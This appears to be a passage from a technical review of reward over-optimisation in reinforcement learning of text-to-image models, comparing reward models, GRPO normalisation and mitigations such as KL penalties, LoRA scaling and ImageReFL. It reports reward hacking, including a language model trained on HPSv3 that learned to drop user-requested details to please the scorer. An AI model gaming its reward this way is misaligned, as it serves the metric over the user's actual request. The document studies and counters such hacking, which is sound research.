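All three rewards in the mixture could have contributed to the over-generalisation. The LAION score rewards an attractive style equally whatever the prompt. HPSv2 and PickScore depend on the prompt, but each also has a part common to all prompts, which acts like an aesthetic score. When a prompt asks for a simple drawing, adding detail raises the common part of the score and lowers the prompt-specific part. If the rise is larger, training favours the detailed picture. The experiment doesn't show which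 reward contributed most, because Clark and colleagues report over-generalisation only for the mixture, and only through sample pictures.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured a similar effect on FLUX in *Pref-GRPO*. They trained the generator with Flow-GRPO on HPSv2 and on several alternatives, using 5,000 prompts and eight pictures per prompt. To evaluate it, they built a benchmark of 600 prompts, each with one to five specific requirements, and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to check every picture against those requirements. The second and third columns give the percentage of requirements met, and the last three give scores not used in training.

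| Reward used to train FLUX | All requirements | Style | PickScore (× 100) | ImageReward | LAION score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 83.90 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.77 | 75.20 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP similarity | 61.81 | 84.92 | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.62 | 86.10 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 88.40 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

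Training on HPSv2 caused an 8.7-point drop in the share of style requirements met, the largest loss in any of the benchmark's ten categories and more than twice the next largest. The model still drew the right subject about as often as before, but less often in the requested style.

The generator also affects whether a bias does visible harm. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) examines inpainting models, which fill in missing parts of a picture, and finds that HPSv2 and PickScore have biases in brightness, composition and colour. After training on HPSv2, BrushNet produced pictures that were too bright, too intricate and unnaturally vivid, while FLUX.1 Fill produced attractive ones. According to the paper, this is because BrushNet's pictures were already vibrant, whereas FLUX.1 Fill's were plain and could use the extra colour. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), the paper's successor, repeats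 the finding.

A developer who tests a reward on one generator can't assume that it will work on another, because a push toward vivid colour can improve dull pictures but spoil ones that are already vibrant. In a long training run, the same reward could presumably improve a single model's pictures at first and then make their colours too vivid.

### Details that drop out

Style is only one of the things a prompt can specify. Wang and colleagues also tested their models on T2I-CompBench, a benchmark for prompts with several objects or properties. The model trained on HPSv2 got better in some categories and worse in others:

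| Category | FLUX before training | After training on HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 77.3 | 78.2 |
| Shape | 48.3 | 51.6 |
| Texture | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| Number of objects | 61.9 | 56.3 |
| Position in the picture | 28.0 | 22.1 |
| Position in depth | 40.0 | 33.8 |

Training improves how objects look but makes their number and position less accurate. HPSv2 compares one vector for the picture with one for the prompt, and this comparison can reflect "red" and "apple" quite well without reflecting that the apple should be to the left of the cup. A generator that puts the apple on the right loses little reward, so training does little to preserve the correct layout.

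ImageReward should have an advantage here because its network connects each word of the prompt with particular parts of the picture. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) describes ImageReward as placing more weight on matching the prompt than PickScore does, which in practice mostly tracks aesthetic appeal. The evidence for a practical benefit is weaker. The model trained on HPSv2 rose from 1.27 to 1.34 on ImageReward, even though it had become worse at counting and placement. ImageReward may not have detected those losses, or more attractive pictures may have outweighed them.

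All three learned scores are also poor at detecting malformed objects. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies rewards for aesthetics, human preference and prompt matching, and finds that each produces its own biases. But models trained on any of them kept producing structural artefacts (errors in the form of the things drawn), which the rewards did not penalise. One likely reason is that all three scorers shrink every picture to 224 by 224 pixels.

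### Tiny gaps made large

The failures so far come from the reward models, but policy gradient training can make them worse by normalising rewards. Suppose three pictures for one prompt have HPSv2 scores of 0.280, 0.281 and 0.282. Their mean is 0.281 and their standard deviation is 0.000816, so GRPO normalises the scores to advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22.

A group with scores of 0.26, 0.28 and 0.30 gets the same advantages as a group with three scores spaced 0.001 apart. With a temperature of 0.01, HPSv2's own formula predicts that 55 per cent of people would prefer the highest-scoring picture to the lowest-scoring one in the close group, and 98 per cent in the spread-out group. Normalisation discards this difference, so a near tie affects training as strongly as a clear win.

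Wang and colleagues call the result an illusory advantage. If one leaves out clipping and the KL penalty, the update from a group is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\frac{1}{\sigma_r}\,\mathbb E\Big[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1T\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\big(\rho_{i,t}\,(r_i-\mu_r)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, $G$ is the number of pictures, $T$ is the number of denoising steps and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability ratio for picture $i$ at step $t$. Halving the spread doubles the effect of any given gap. The fall in HPSv3's spread from 1.07 to 0.82 would make the same gap count about 30 per cent more late in training than at the start.

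Normalisation magnifies small gaps between scores, which is harmless if the gaps are real. Three pictures whose JPEG files differ by a few bytes also get full-sized advantages, but file size ranks them correctly. Random errors in a learned score largely cancel because they point in different directions from one group to the next. A small, consistent bias is more dangerous because it adds up. If slightly stronger colour adds 0.001 to the HPSv2 score and the pictures are otherwise equal, the more colourful picture scores higher in every such group, and normalisation turns that 0.001 into a full-sized advantage each time.

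Pref-GRPO, the method Wang and colleagues propose, replaces each picture's score with its win rate. A vision-language model compares every pair in the group, and picture $i$ gets

$$w_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbf 1(x_i\succ x_j)$$

the share of its comparisons that it wins. GRPO then normalises the win rates in the usual way. In the experiment on FLUX, this method did best on the 600-prompt benchmark and on all the held-out scores in the table above. It also avoided the oversaturated colour that came with HPSv2 and the unnaturally dark pictures that came with UnifiedReward.

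This success doesn't establish Wang and colleagues' explanation that win rates help because they spread out between 0 and 1. The final step divides by the standard deviation again, which removes the extra spread. If the judge ranks the three pictures above in the same order as HPSv2, their win rates are 0, 0.5 and 1, and their advantages are still −1.22, 0 and +1.22.

Win rates can magnify a near tie even more when the gaps between scores are uneven. Scores of 0.280, 0.281 and 0.300 give advantages of −0.76, −0.65 and +1.41, so training treats the two lower-scoring pictures almost the same. Their win rates give advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22, which widens the gap between those two pictures from 0.11 to 1.22.

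Pairwise comparison can still help when the judge can't really separate three pictures. Its choices may form a circle, in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. Every win rate is then 0.5, so no picture gets an advantage. A scorer that scores each picture separately can't produce such a circle.

The quality of the judge probably matters more. Pref-GRPO changed both the form of the reward and the judge, replacing HPSv2 or the ordinary version of UnifiedReward with a related model, UnifiedReward-Think. The other rows of the table also suggest that the judge matters. Training on UnifiedReward used the same normalisation as training on HPSv2, yet the model met more of its prompts' requirements than before training. Adding CLIP similarity to HPSv2 brought the overall result back to slightly above its starting level. Normalisation may strengthen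 a bias, but the reward seems to determine which parts of the prompt suffer. Training on win rates calculated from HPSv2 would test how much the pairwise form contributes.

### How researchers detect over-optimisation

A reward curve can rise because the pictures are improving or because the generator is exploiting errors in the score, so researchers use three kinds of additional evidence to tell which.

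#### Held-out scores

Clark and colleagues trained on HPSv2 and measured PickScore as an approximate check. If PickScore stops rising while HPSv2 keeps rising, the later gains are probably specific to HPSv2. The check takes almost no compute, and researchers can repeat it on every saved version of the model.

PickScore and HPSv2 can share errors because both started from the same CLIP network, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, before further training on human choices. If that network represents a hand with five fingers and a hand with six in nearly the same way, neither score can penalise the sixth finger unless the further training fixed the problem. A texture that moves the CLIP embedding toward "beautiful painting" without making the picture more beautiful may also raise both scores. The LAION score uses a different CLIP network, but one trained for the same task of matching web images with captions.

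Training FLUX on HPSv2 raised PickScore, ImageReward and the LAION score while the share of requirements met fell, so agreement among these scores can be misleading. A shared CLIP network can't fully explain the agreement, because ImageReward uses BLIP. ImageReward's annotators and HPSv2's followed similar priorities and may have had similar tastes.

The pictures may have become more attractive, in which case the held-out scores correctly reflected their looks but not their other qualities. A rise in a related score is therefore weak evidence that a model has improved overall. A fall is more informative, because the scores' shared features and preferences would normally raise both.

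A better check measures something the reward is known to miss. GenEval uses an object detector to count and locate objects, and the benchmark from Wang and colleagues asks a vision-language model about one requirement at a time. Both checks make errors. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the prompts and also scored the images, so any requirement it misunderstands could affect both steps. But errors in counting objects are unlikely to be correlated with a reward's bias toward vivid colour.

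#### Diversity measures

Researchers can detect diversity collapse by generating many pictures for the same prompt from different starting noise and measuring how much they differ, for example by the average distance between their embeddings. Repeating the prompt is necessary because a model that always draws the same dog and the same castle would still look varied if the test used each prompt only once.

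The spread of reward scores doesn't reliably measure how varied the pictures are. A watercolour and a photograph can have the same HPSv2 score, so a narrow range of scores doesn't prove that the pictures are alike. The HPSv3++ paper reports an example in which the spread of the new scorer's values grew from 1.23 to 2.67 during training while the pictures became more similar. The scorer's training explicitly rewarded a larger spread, so the increase can't be evidence of greater variety.

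Embedding distances also miss some similarities, especially when the embeddings come from CLIP. They are good at showing whether a set includes different subjects and styles, but less good at showing whether every face has the same features. Looking at a grid of pictures also helps, and is how Clark and colleagues noticed the collapse under the LAION score.

#### Blind comparison by people

The most direct test is to show people one picture from the original model and one from the trained model, in random order and without saying which is which. The prompts should not come from the training set. The number of prompts limits how small a difference the test can detect. With one judgement per prompt, a result near 50 per cent has a standard error of 5 points for 100 prompts and 2.2 points for 500. Several judgements of the same picture help less than the same number spread over new prompts.

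A comparison can show that training improved a generator only if it includes the original model. HPSv3++ reports a study in which 12 people compared a generator trained on the new scorer with one trained on HPSv3, using 100 prompts. This can show which reward was better, but both generators could have been worse than the model they started from.

A human test that gives raters the same instructions as HPSv2's annotators could approve a model that makes beautiful pictures that don't match the prompt. Asking raters about looks and prompt matching separately would reveal the trade-off.

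### HPSv3 against a Gemini judge

The newer HPSv3 is more accurate than the other scores in the table, but it hasn't escaped these problems. Lim and Gandelsman (2026), in *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models*, used it in an unusual set-up. They left the image generator's weights unchanged and trained a language model to choose its settings for each request. In separate runs, the language model controlled one of four things:

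- the prompt passed to the generator, which could change between denoising steps
- the negative prompt, a description of what the picture should not contain
- the strength of guidance
- the noise schedule, which determines how much noise remains at each step

Lim and Gandelsman trained the language model with GRPO, once using HPSv3 as the reward and once using the choices of Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini compared pairs of pictures on how well they matched the prompt and how good they looked. It judged every pair in both orders to prevent a bias toward the first or second picture, and conflicting answers counted as a tie.

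The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the learned settings won against the generator's default settings, counting a tie as half a win. The learned settings all came from training on HPSv3.

| Generator | What the language model controlled | Win rate by HPSv3 | Win rate by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Prompt | 65.4 | 37.7 |
| | Negative prompt | 73.8 | 57.3 |
| | Guidance | 63.3 | 42.3 |
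| | Noise schedule | 47.9 | 52.7 |
| FLUX | Prompt | 67.5 | 12.5 |
| | Negative prompt | 42.5 | 65.8 |
| | Guidance | 65.0 | 47.4 |
| | Noise schedule | 65.8 | 57.9 |

In four of the eight runs, the learned settings won more than half the comparisons according to HPSv3 and fewer than half according to Gemini. One of these, guidance on FLUX, is too close to 50% to be strong evidence of disagreement, since comparable results in the paper have a margin of error of about 5 points. The gap is very large for prompts on FLUX, where HPSv3 favoured the pictures made with the learned settings about two thirds of the time, while Gemini preferred the default ones in about seven cases out of eight.

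The two judges sometimes agreed, as on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where both favoured the learned negative prompts. On FLUX, the negative prompts did badly on HPSv3, the reward used to learn them, but well with Gemini. The FLUX run looks like a failure of optimisation, and Lim and Gandelsman don't explain it.

The large losses for prompts fit their finding that the language model learned to ignore small but important details in the user's request and optimize for attractive pictures instead. This is easy when the model rewrites the prompt, because it can leave a detail out.

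HPSv3 doesn't reliably penalise such an omission. In one example, the user asked for a White House hallway in the style of a black-and-white film. HPSv3 gave 10.95 to a colour picture and 9.28 to a black-and-white one. If one ignores HPSv3's uncertainty estimate, that gap predicts that 84 per cent of people would prefer the colour picture.

Training on Gemini's choices didn't produce the same conflict for prompts. Gemini preferred the resulting pictures in 60 per cent of comparisons on both generators, and HPSv3 preferred them in 52 per cent on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 58 per cent on FLUX. People also preferred the Stable Diffusion 3.5 pictures, 56 per cent of the time, on the same collection of ordinary user requests.

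This gives some reason to trust Gemini as a judge, though its margin was larger than the human one, as expected of the judge that supplied the reward. Lim and Gandelsman report no human comparison for the settings trained on HPSv3, so the 12.5 per cent is based only on Gemini's judgments.

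## Ways to limit over-optimisation and what they achieved

Researchers who want to prevent over-optimisation either constrain the optimiser or repair the reward, and some of the methods below do both. The argument for constraining the optimiser is that a learned score is most reliable for pictures like the ones people compared, so training shouldn't move the generator far from them. The argument for repairing the reward is that a constraint holds back real improvements as well as exploits.

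### Stopping early

The constraint that needs the fewest resources is to stop training before the images get worse. Black and colleagues judged that point by eye. Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2, saved versions of the model during training, and scored each with a second measure, PickScore. This takes only storage space and a little scoring, but a researcher who picks the version with the highest PickScore can no longer use PickScore as an independent check on it.

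Early stopping works best when the useful changes come before the harmful ones. But in *ImageReFL*, Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 with ReFL and found that variety declined as the reward rose, so stopping earlier preserves variety only by giving up some of the reward.

### The KL penalty

If training found the exact optimum of the expected reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the model would produce each picture with probability

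$$p^*(x_0\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z(c)}\;p_{\text{pre}}(x_0\mid c)\,\exp\!\big(r(x_0,c)/\beta\big)$$

where $p_{\text{pre}}$ is the pretrained model's probability and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the pretrained model produces two pictures equally often, and their HPSv2 scores are 0.28 and 0.29. With $\beta=0.01$, the optimal model produces the second picture 2.7 times as often as the first. With $\beta=0.001$, it produces it about 22,000 times as often. A weak penalty therefore allows almost complete collapse, even though the objective still includes it.

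The probability of a finished picture is intractable, so DPOK penalises an upper bound on the divergence, which it can calculate from the individual denoising steps:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}}(x_0\mid c)\big)\;\le\;\sum_t \mathbb E\left[\frac{\lVert\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\mu_{\text{pre}}(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right]$$

In the DPOK experiments, which used ImageReward, the penalty helped keep the LAION aesthetic score high while the reward rose. People also judged DPOK's pictures, but they compared them with pictures from a model trained by supervised fine-tuning, so this comparison tested the whole method and not the penalty alone. The later comparison with DDPO doesn't isolate the penalty either, because the two algorithms differ in other ways.

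The Flow-GRPO paper compares training Stable Diffusion 3.5 with and without the penalty. Without it, image quality fell when the reward was based on whether a picture contained the right objects, and different starting noise led to similar pictures when the reward was PickScore. With a well-chosen penalty, the model reached about the same reward and largely avoided both problems, but training took longer. The paper's evidence is automatic scores and sample pictures.

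Liu and colleagues measured variety on the same generator and on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and found that the penalty helped much less. It recovered only a little of the variety that GRPO lost under HPSv2. With PickScore as the reward, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a Vendi score of 43.7 with the penalty and 36.9 without it, compared with 79.0 before reward training. The penalty also lowered the reward in that run from 0.59 to 0.55, on a scale from 0 to 1. A stronger penalty might have preserved more variety but lowered the reward further.

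Part of the explanation is that training computes the penalty on pictures the current model generates. Liu and colleagues point out that once the model stops generating a certain kind of picture, there are no samples of that kind left to produce a signal that would bring it back.

Another difficulty is that GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation $\sigma_r$ but leaves the penalty unchanged. Within a group, maximising $r/\sigma_r-\beta D$ is equivalent to maximising $r-\beta\sigma_r D$, where $D$ is the divergence, so the penalty gets weaker relative to the raw reward as the scores move closer together. If their standard deviation falls from 1.07 to 0.82, as it did in one HPSv3 run, the penalty loses 23 per cent of its strength even though $\beta$ is unchanged.

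### Scaling down the LoRA weights

A user can weaken the effect of LoRA training afterwards by multiplying the added weights by a factor $\alpha$ below one. Clark and colleagues found that lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0 changed the pictures smoothly from the trained style back to the original.

LoRA scaling worked better than early stopping or a KL penalty when models were trained on HPSv2 and checked with PickScore. It was also more convenient than the penalty, because many values of the scaling factor $\alpha$ could be tried on one trained model, while each value of the penalty weight $\beta$ required training a new one. Scaling takes almost no extra compute.

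The result is weaker evidence against KL penalties in general. Clark and colleagues calculated their penalty only at the last denoising step, whereas DPOK adds up the divergence over all steps. Training through the last step changes the whole denoising process, so the composition of a model's images could change a lot while its last-step predictions stayed close to the original ones. No people rated the images, and PickScore could have missed errors it shares with HPSv2.

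### Two attempts to restore variety

Clark and colleagues also tried to prevent the collapse that the LAION aesthetic score causes. They first added dropout to the scorer, so that each evaluation ignored a random part of the network. A picture tuned to one version of the scorer should then score lower on the next. The image generator still collapsed, even with a dropout rate of 0.95.

This failure follows from the scorer's formula. Suppose dropout keeps each entry of the embedding $z$ with probability 0.05 and multiplies the surviving entries by 20, as standard dropout does. If $m$ is the random vector of ones and zeros, the average score is

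$$\mathbb E\big[\,w\cdot 20\,(m\odot z)+b\,\big]=w\cdot z+b$$

which is the ordinary aesthetic score. Dropout between the layers gives the same average, because the layers are linear. It makes each gradient noisier, but the picture with the highest average score stays the same.

Clark and colleagues also tried adding a reward for differences between the pictures in a batch. To save computation, they paired the first picture with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on, instead of comparing all possible pairs. They measured the differences by squared pixel error or by LPIPS, a neural network's estimate of how different two pictures look. Neither measure gave satisfactory results. A large weight on LPIPS made the pictures more varied but lowered the aesthetic score and could make them overly stylised.

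The pairing may have been part of the problem. If each picture's prompt is a random choice from 45 animals, only about one pair in 45 has the same prompt. The term therefore mostly rewards the model for making a wolf look different from a rabbit, and does little to encourage it to draw different wolves.

### Protecting the early steps

Composition takes shape early in denoising, so several methods try to preserve variety by leaving the early steps to the pretrained model. Barceló and colleagues found support for this idea by starting pictures with a DDPO-trained model and finishing them with the original model. Most of the change from training was already present after the early steps.

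Their method, hierarchical reward fine-tuning (HRF), starts each training example from a partly noised picture whose broad composition is already in place. DDPO trains only the remaining steps. One version takes its starting points from three fixed ranges of steps. The other, HRF-D, scores possible starting points by how much the reward improves, minus a penalty for distance from the starting picture, and chooses those with the highest scores. The table shows the results for the face model trained on the LAION score.

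| Method | LAION score | Gain | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.11 | – | 10.34 |
| DDPO | 5.55 | 0.44 | 4.55 |
| HRF, fixed ranges | 5.18 | 0.07 | 9.89 |
| HRF-D | 5.41 | 0.30 | 9.59 |

The version with fixed ranges kept nearly all the original variety, but it achieved only a sixth of DDPO's gain in reward, and a model that has barely changed will naturally stay varied. HRF-D is more impressive, with two thirds of DDPO's gain and 93 per cent of the original Vendi score. Showing that the method caused the difference would require a DDPO model stopped at the same reward as HRF-D, 5.41, which would probably have kept more variety than the one at 5.55. HRF-D also used a learning rate 30 times as high as DDPO's in this task.

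For large JPEG files, HRF-D did better than the early-stopped DDPO model on both measures, with a higher average file size and a Vendi score of 10.30, compared with 8.63. It takes more computation, because it must finish and score pictures from many starting points before choosing one. Barceló and colleagues used no human raters.

Sorokin and colleagues apply the same idea when generating pictures. In their method, combined generation, the original model does the first denoising steps and the reward-trained model does the rest. This needs no new training, but a model trained with ordinary ReFL has to run for at least half of the steps, and often more, to improve the pictures much. When it runs for that many steps, it also influences the composition.

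Their training method, ImageReFL, teaches the model to make its improvements in fewer steps:

1. Take a real captioned photograph and add noise up to an intermediate step.
2. Let the model denoise it, score the result, and carry the reward's derivative back through one step, as in ReFL.
3. Add the ordinary denoising loss, which keeps the model close to real pictures.
4. After every three updates of this kind, make one ordinary ReFL update that starts from pure noise.

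The table compares the methods after training on HPSv2.1. Variety is the average distance between pictures generated from the same prompt, measured with DINO, an image network trained without captions. A lower FID is better.

| Generator | Method | HPSv2.1 (× 100) | ImageReward | Variety | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ReFL | 37.80 | 1.16 | 0.172 | 48.4 |
| | ReFL, original model for 10 of 40 steps | 36.83 | 1.07 | 0.220 | 39.8 |
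| | ImageReFL, original model for 30 of 40 steps | 37.00 | 1.18 | 0.220 | 39.9 |
| SDXL | ReFL | 39.31 | 1.48 | 0.153 | 45.3 |
| | ReFL, original model for 20 of 40 steps | 37.02 | 1.45 | 0.232 | 29.0 |
| | ImageReFL, original model for 35 of 40 steps | 37.00 | 1.52 | 0.212 | 31.7 |

Switching models, which can be done with an existing ReFL model, produced most of the gain in variety. ImageReFL mainly improved the reward side of the trade-off. It scored lower than ReFL on HPSv2.1, the training reward, but slightly higher on ImageReward, which suggests that some of ReFL's extra HPSv2.1 score was over-optimisation. The table has no row for the original models, so it doesn't show how much of their variety either method recovered.

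Sorokin and colleagues also had twenty participants compare rows of pictures from ReFL and ImageReFL, with three people judging each pair of rows. The table gives ImageReFL's win rate in per cent.

| Question | SD 1.5, HPSv2.1 | SD 1.5, PickScore | SDXL, HPSv2.1 | SDXL, PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which row is more diverse? | 74.0 | 74.1 | 68.5 | 77.3 |
| Which matches the text better? | 51.8 | 56.5 | 70.7 | 60.8 |
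| Which is more appealing? | 45.9 | 73.3 | 72.3 | 68.8 |

People noticed the extra variety in all four set-ups and found ImageReFL's pictures more appealing in three of them. These human judgements are better evidence than another model's score, but the study doesn't report a comparison with the generator before training.

Training took about 9 hours for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 40 hours for SDXL on one high-end graphics processor, the same as for ReFL. A larger drawback is that anyone who generates pictures this way has to keep two sets of weights, because Sorokin and colleagues trained the full denoising network. A LoRA version would presumably need much less extra storage, since the program could switch on the small added matrices partway through generation.

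### Rewarding variety during training

DRIFT, Liu and colleagues' method, changes GRPO in three ways. It generates twice as many pictures as it needs for each prompt and trains on the half with the most similar rewards, so that extreme rewards don't dominate the update. It adds random noise to the prompt's embedding, with more noise in the early steps than in the late ones. It also gives each picture a bonus for differing from the others in its group.

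The bonus comes from a technique called potential-based reward shaping. At each denoising step, the model receives the change in a diversity measure $d$. Over the whole process these changes cancel, apart from the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\, d(x_{T-t-1})-d(x_{T-t})\big]=\gamma^T d(x_0)-d(x_T)$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor. Liu and colleagues treat the diversity of the initial noise, $d(x_T)$, as zero, so the program only has to measure the finished pictures. The bonus changes what training favours, because the remaining term, $\gamma^T d(x_0)$, depends on which pictures the model produces. Liu and colleagues present a proof that the bonus leaves the optimal model unchanged, but the usual guarantee for this technique requires the potential at the end of the process to be the same for every outcome, and here it isn't. The theory is therefore flawed, but the change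 to the optimum probably helps in practice, because without it a collapsed model that was optimal before would still be optimal.

The table gives results for training on HPSv2, with the reward normalised to run from 0 to 1. DreamSim is a learned measure of how different two pictures look. DiverseGRPO is a competing method that groups similar pictures and applies a stronger KL penalty early on.

| Generator | Training | Reward | DreamSim | Vendi score | Recall |
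|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 0.30 | 0.748 | 79.0 | 1.00 |
| | GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.60 | 0.434 | 44.1 | 0.35 |
| | DiverseGRPO | 0.65 | 0.489 | 48.7 | 0.37 |
| | DRIFT | 0.93 | 0.574 | 45.9 | 0.37 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | None | 0.23 | 0.647 | 72.7 | 1.00 |
| | GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.79 | 0.403 | 35.7 | 0.09 |
| | DiverseGRPO | 0.83 | 0.407 | 31.5 | 0.07 |
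| | DRIFT | 0.90 | 0.446 | 39.0 | 0.09 |

DRIFT reached the highest reward on both generators without losing more variety than the KL penalty did, but it restored little of the variety that training had destroyed. Its clearest advantage on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is in DreamSim, which it uses during training. On the Vendi score and recall, which it doesn't train on, it is only slightly ahead of GRPO with a KL penalty. The paper's largest headline gain, 81 per cent, is the average improvement in recall on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with PickScore as the reward. DRIFT's recall in that test was 0.17, compared with 0.07 to 0.14 for the other methods, so it still missed more than four fifths of the original range.

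An HPSv2 reward of 0.93 may not mean better pictures, because DRIFT addresses collapse but not errors in the score. It may also push a model further into the range where HPSv2 is unreliable. The main comparisons use automatic measures, which can't show whether people would like the pictures. DRIFT also has to generate twice as many candidates and measure the differences between them.

### Mixing rewards

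Adding several rewards together makes it harder for the generator to exploit a quirk of any one. Clark and colleagues trained their largest model on 10 × PickScore + 2 × HPSv2 + 0.05 × LAION score. The weights differ by up to a factor of 200 because the gradients of the three rewards have very different sizes.

Without the weights, the LAION score would supply about 94 per cent of the total gain, based on rough numbers from other experiments. Training on HPSv2 raised that score by about 0.084, DanceGRPO raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's PickScore by about 0.015, and a gain of 1.5 points on the LAION score is realistic. With the weights, and assuming the same scale for PickScore, the gains become 0.17 for HPSv2, 0.15 for PickScore and 0.075 for the LAION score, so all three matter.

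A trainer can also mix rewards after training. Clark and colleagues trained separate LoRA weights on PickScore and HPSv2, multiplied each set by its own factor, and added both to the same model. The pictures combined the styles learned from the two rewards and were more saturated and detailed than the original model's. This method requires two training runs, but users can then adjust the balance between the rewards without further training.

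Mixing rewards can't remove an error that they all share. All three scores in the large run rely on CLIP, and the model still added detail to drawings that should have been simple. Clark and colleagues also scaled the model's LoRA weights by 0.75 to reduce over-optimisation, so they evidently didn't think mixing was enough. They judged the pictures themselves and ran no user study.

### A larger reward model with newer data

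The most direct fix is to train a better reward model. For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues had 9 to 19 people choose between the pictures in each pair, using pictures from newer generators. They kept only the pairs with very high agreement for training, and added filtered data from HPD v2, ImageReward and PickScore, along with choices by Midjourney users. The training set had about 1.5 million pairs.

They also replaced CLIP with a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. Comparing their experiments and the original HPSv2 can separate the effect of the network from that of the data. The table shows percentage accuracy on the HPD v3 test set.

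| Network | Trained on HPD v2 | Trained on the HPSv3 data |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 65.3 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 66.6 | 76.9 |

The larger network barely improved on CLIP when trained on the old data, so only the new network and new data together brought a large gain. A developer who collects new comparisons but keeps the old network may therefore see little benefit. Some of HPSv3's advantage is also specific to this test set, which resembles its training data. On ImageReward's test set, HPSv3 led HPSv2 by only about one point.

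HPSv3 also predicts how uncertain each score is. It treats the score of picture $i$ as a bell curve with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and averages the usual preference formula over both curves:

$$P(x_1\succ x_2)=\iint \sigma(r_1-r_2)\;\mathcal N(r_1;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)\;\mathcal N(r_2;\mu_2,\sigma_2^2)\;dr_1\,dr_2$$

A gap of 1.67 between two scores with no uncertainty predicts that 84 per cent of people prefer the higher-scoring picture. If each score has a standard deviation of 1, the prediction falls to about 78 per cent. The network can therefore express doubt about a label by making the scores less certain, instead of forcing them apart. This raised accuracy modestly, from 76.3 to 76.9 per cent on HPD v3 and from 70.6 to 72.8 per cent on PickScore's test set.

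Two smaller changes address known weaknesses of the older scores. HPSv3 is trained on pictures resized to about 448 by 448 pixels, so it can pick up more detail than HPSv2. Ma and colleagues also found that the open LAION aesthetic model was strongly biased towards oil paintings, so they trained a replacement on 20,000 annotated pictures to select the photographs for HPD v3.

Ma and colleagues used HPSv3 and ImageReward separately to pick the best generator for a prompt and then to refine its pictures over several rounds. In a study with 100 pictures, people preferred the HPSv3 results to the ImageReward results 87 per cent of the time. However, selection puts less pressure on a score than training does, because the generators never trained on it. Better accuracy also doesn't prevent every exploit, since the prompts that a language model learned by training on HPSv3 did badly with a Gemini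 judge.

HPSv3 also costs much more than its predecessors. Training took 48 high-end graphics processors, and every reward query runs a 7-billion-parameter network.

### A reward that depends on the generator

HPSv3 gives a picture the same score regardless of which generator made it or how long that generator has trained. The HPSv3++ paper argues that this is a mistake because the score becomes less reliable as pictures become less like HPSv3's training data. HPSv3++ estimates the generator's ability from the picture and takes the current stage of reinforcement learning as an input. It uses both to scale and shift its network's internal values before producing a score.

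The most useful part is probably the new human data, which is 212,000 choices between pictures that a single generator, Qwen-Image, made for the same prompt. Policy gradient training needs this kind of comparison, and HPSv2's training data had none. People judged prompt matching and looks separately, so an attractive picture that ignored the prompt could win on one question and lose on the other. The question about looks also covered anatomy and visible artefacts.

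To clean this data, the program discarded a human choice when both HPSv3 and a vision-language model disagreed with it. This removed about a third of the choices on prompt matching and more than a quarter of those on looks. Some were surely mistakes, but others may have been cases where people noticed something that both models missed, and these are the most valuable examples for repairing a reward. The test pairs come from the same cleaned set, so the reported accuracies of 88.1 per cent for prompt matching and 79.1 per cent for looks are probably too high.

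To learn from the new data without forgetting the old, training compares two gradients at each update, $g_{\text{new}}$ from the new data and $g_{\text{ref}}$ from the old. If they conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, it removes the conflicting part:

$$g_{\text{proj}}=g_{\text{new}}-\frac{g_{\text{new}}\cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{ref}}$$

For example, if the new data calls for a change of $(1,-1)$ and the old data for $(0,1)$, the update becomes $(1,0)$.

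A later stage uses pictures without human labels and rewards the scorer for spreading out its scores within each group. There is little evidence that this step helps. In a test of 3,000 updates, increasing the spread left accuracy on HPD v3 unchanged at about 77.5 per cent, while reducing the spread lowered it to 75.5 per cent. GRPO's normalisation would also cancel any uniform stretching of the scores.

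The full model reached 86.7 per cent accuracy on HPD v3, almost ten points higher than HPSv3. Generators trained on it also improved on GenEval, which is not a preference score. The paper's human study did not include the original model. The reward curve is also harder to interpret, because the same picture can get different scores at different stages of training.

### A reward that keeps learning

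The scores described so far stay fixed while the generator trains, so it can keep exploiting any error it finds. *The Image as Its Own Reward*, by Mao and colleagues, updates the reward model during training. The reward model learns to distinguish a set of reference images from the generator's current output, and the generator learns to produce images that the reward model scores like the references. If the generator starts adding an oily texture because it raises the score, the next update to the reward model can lower the score for that texture, because it appears in the generated images and not in the references.

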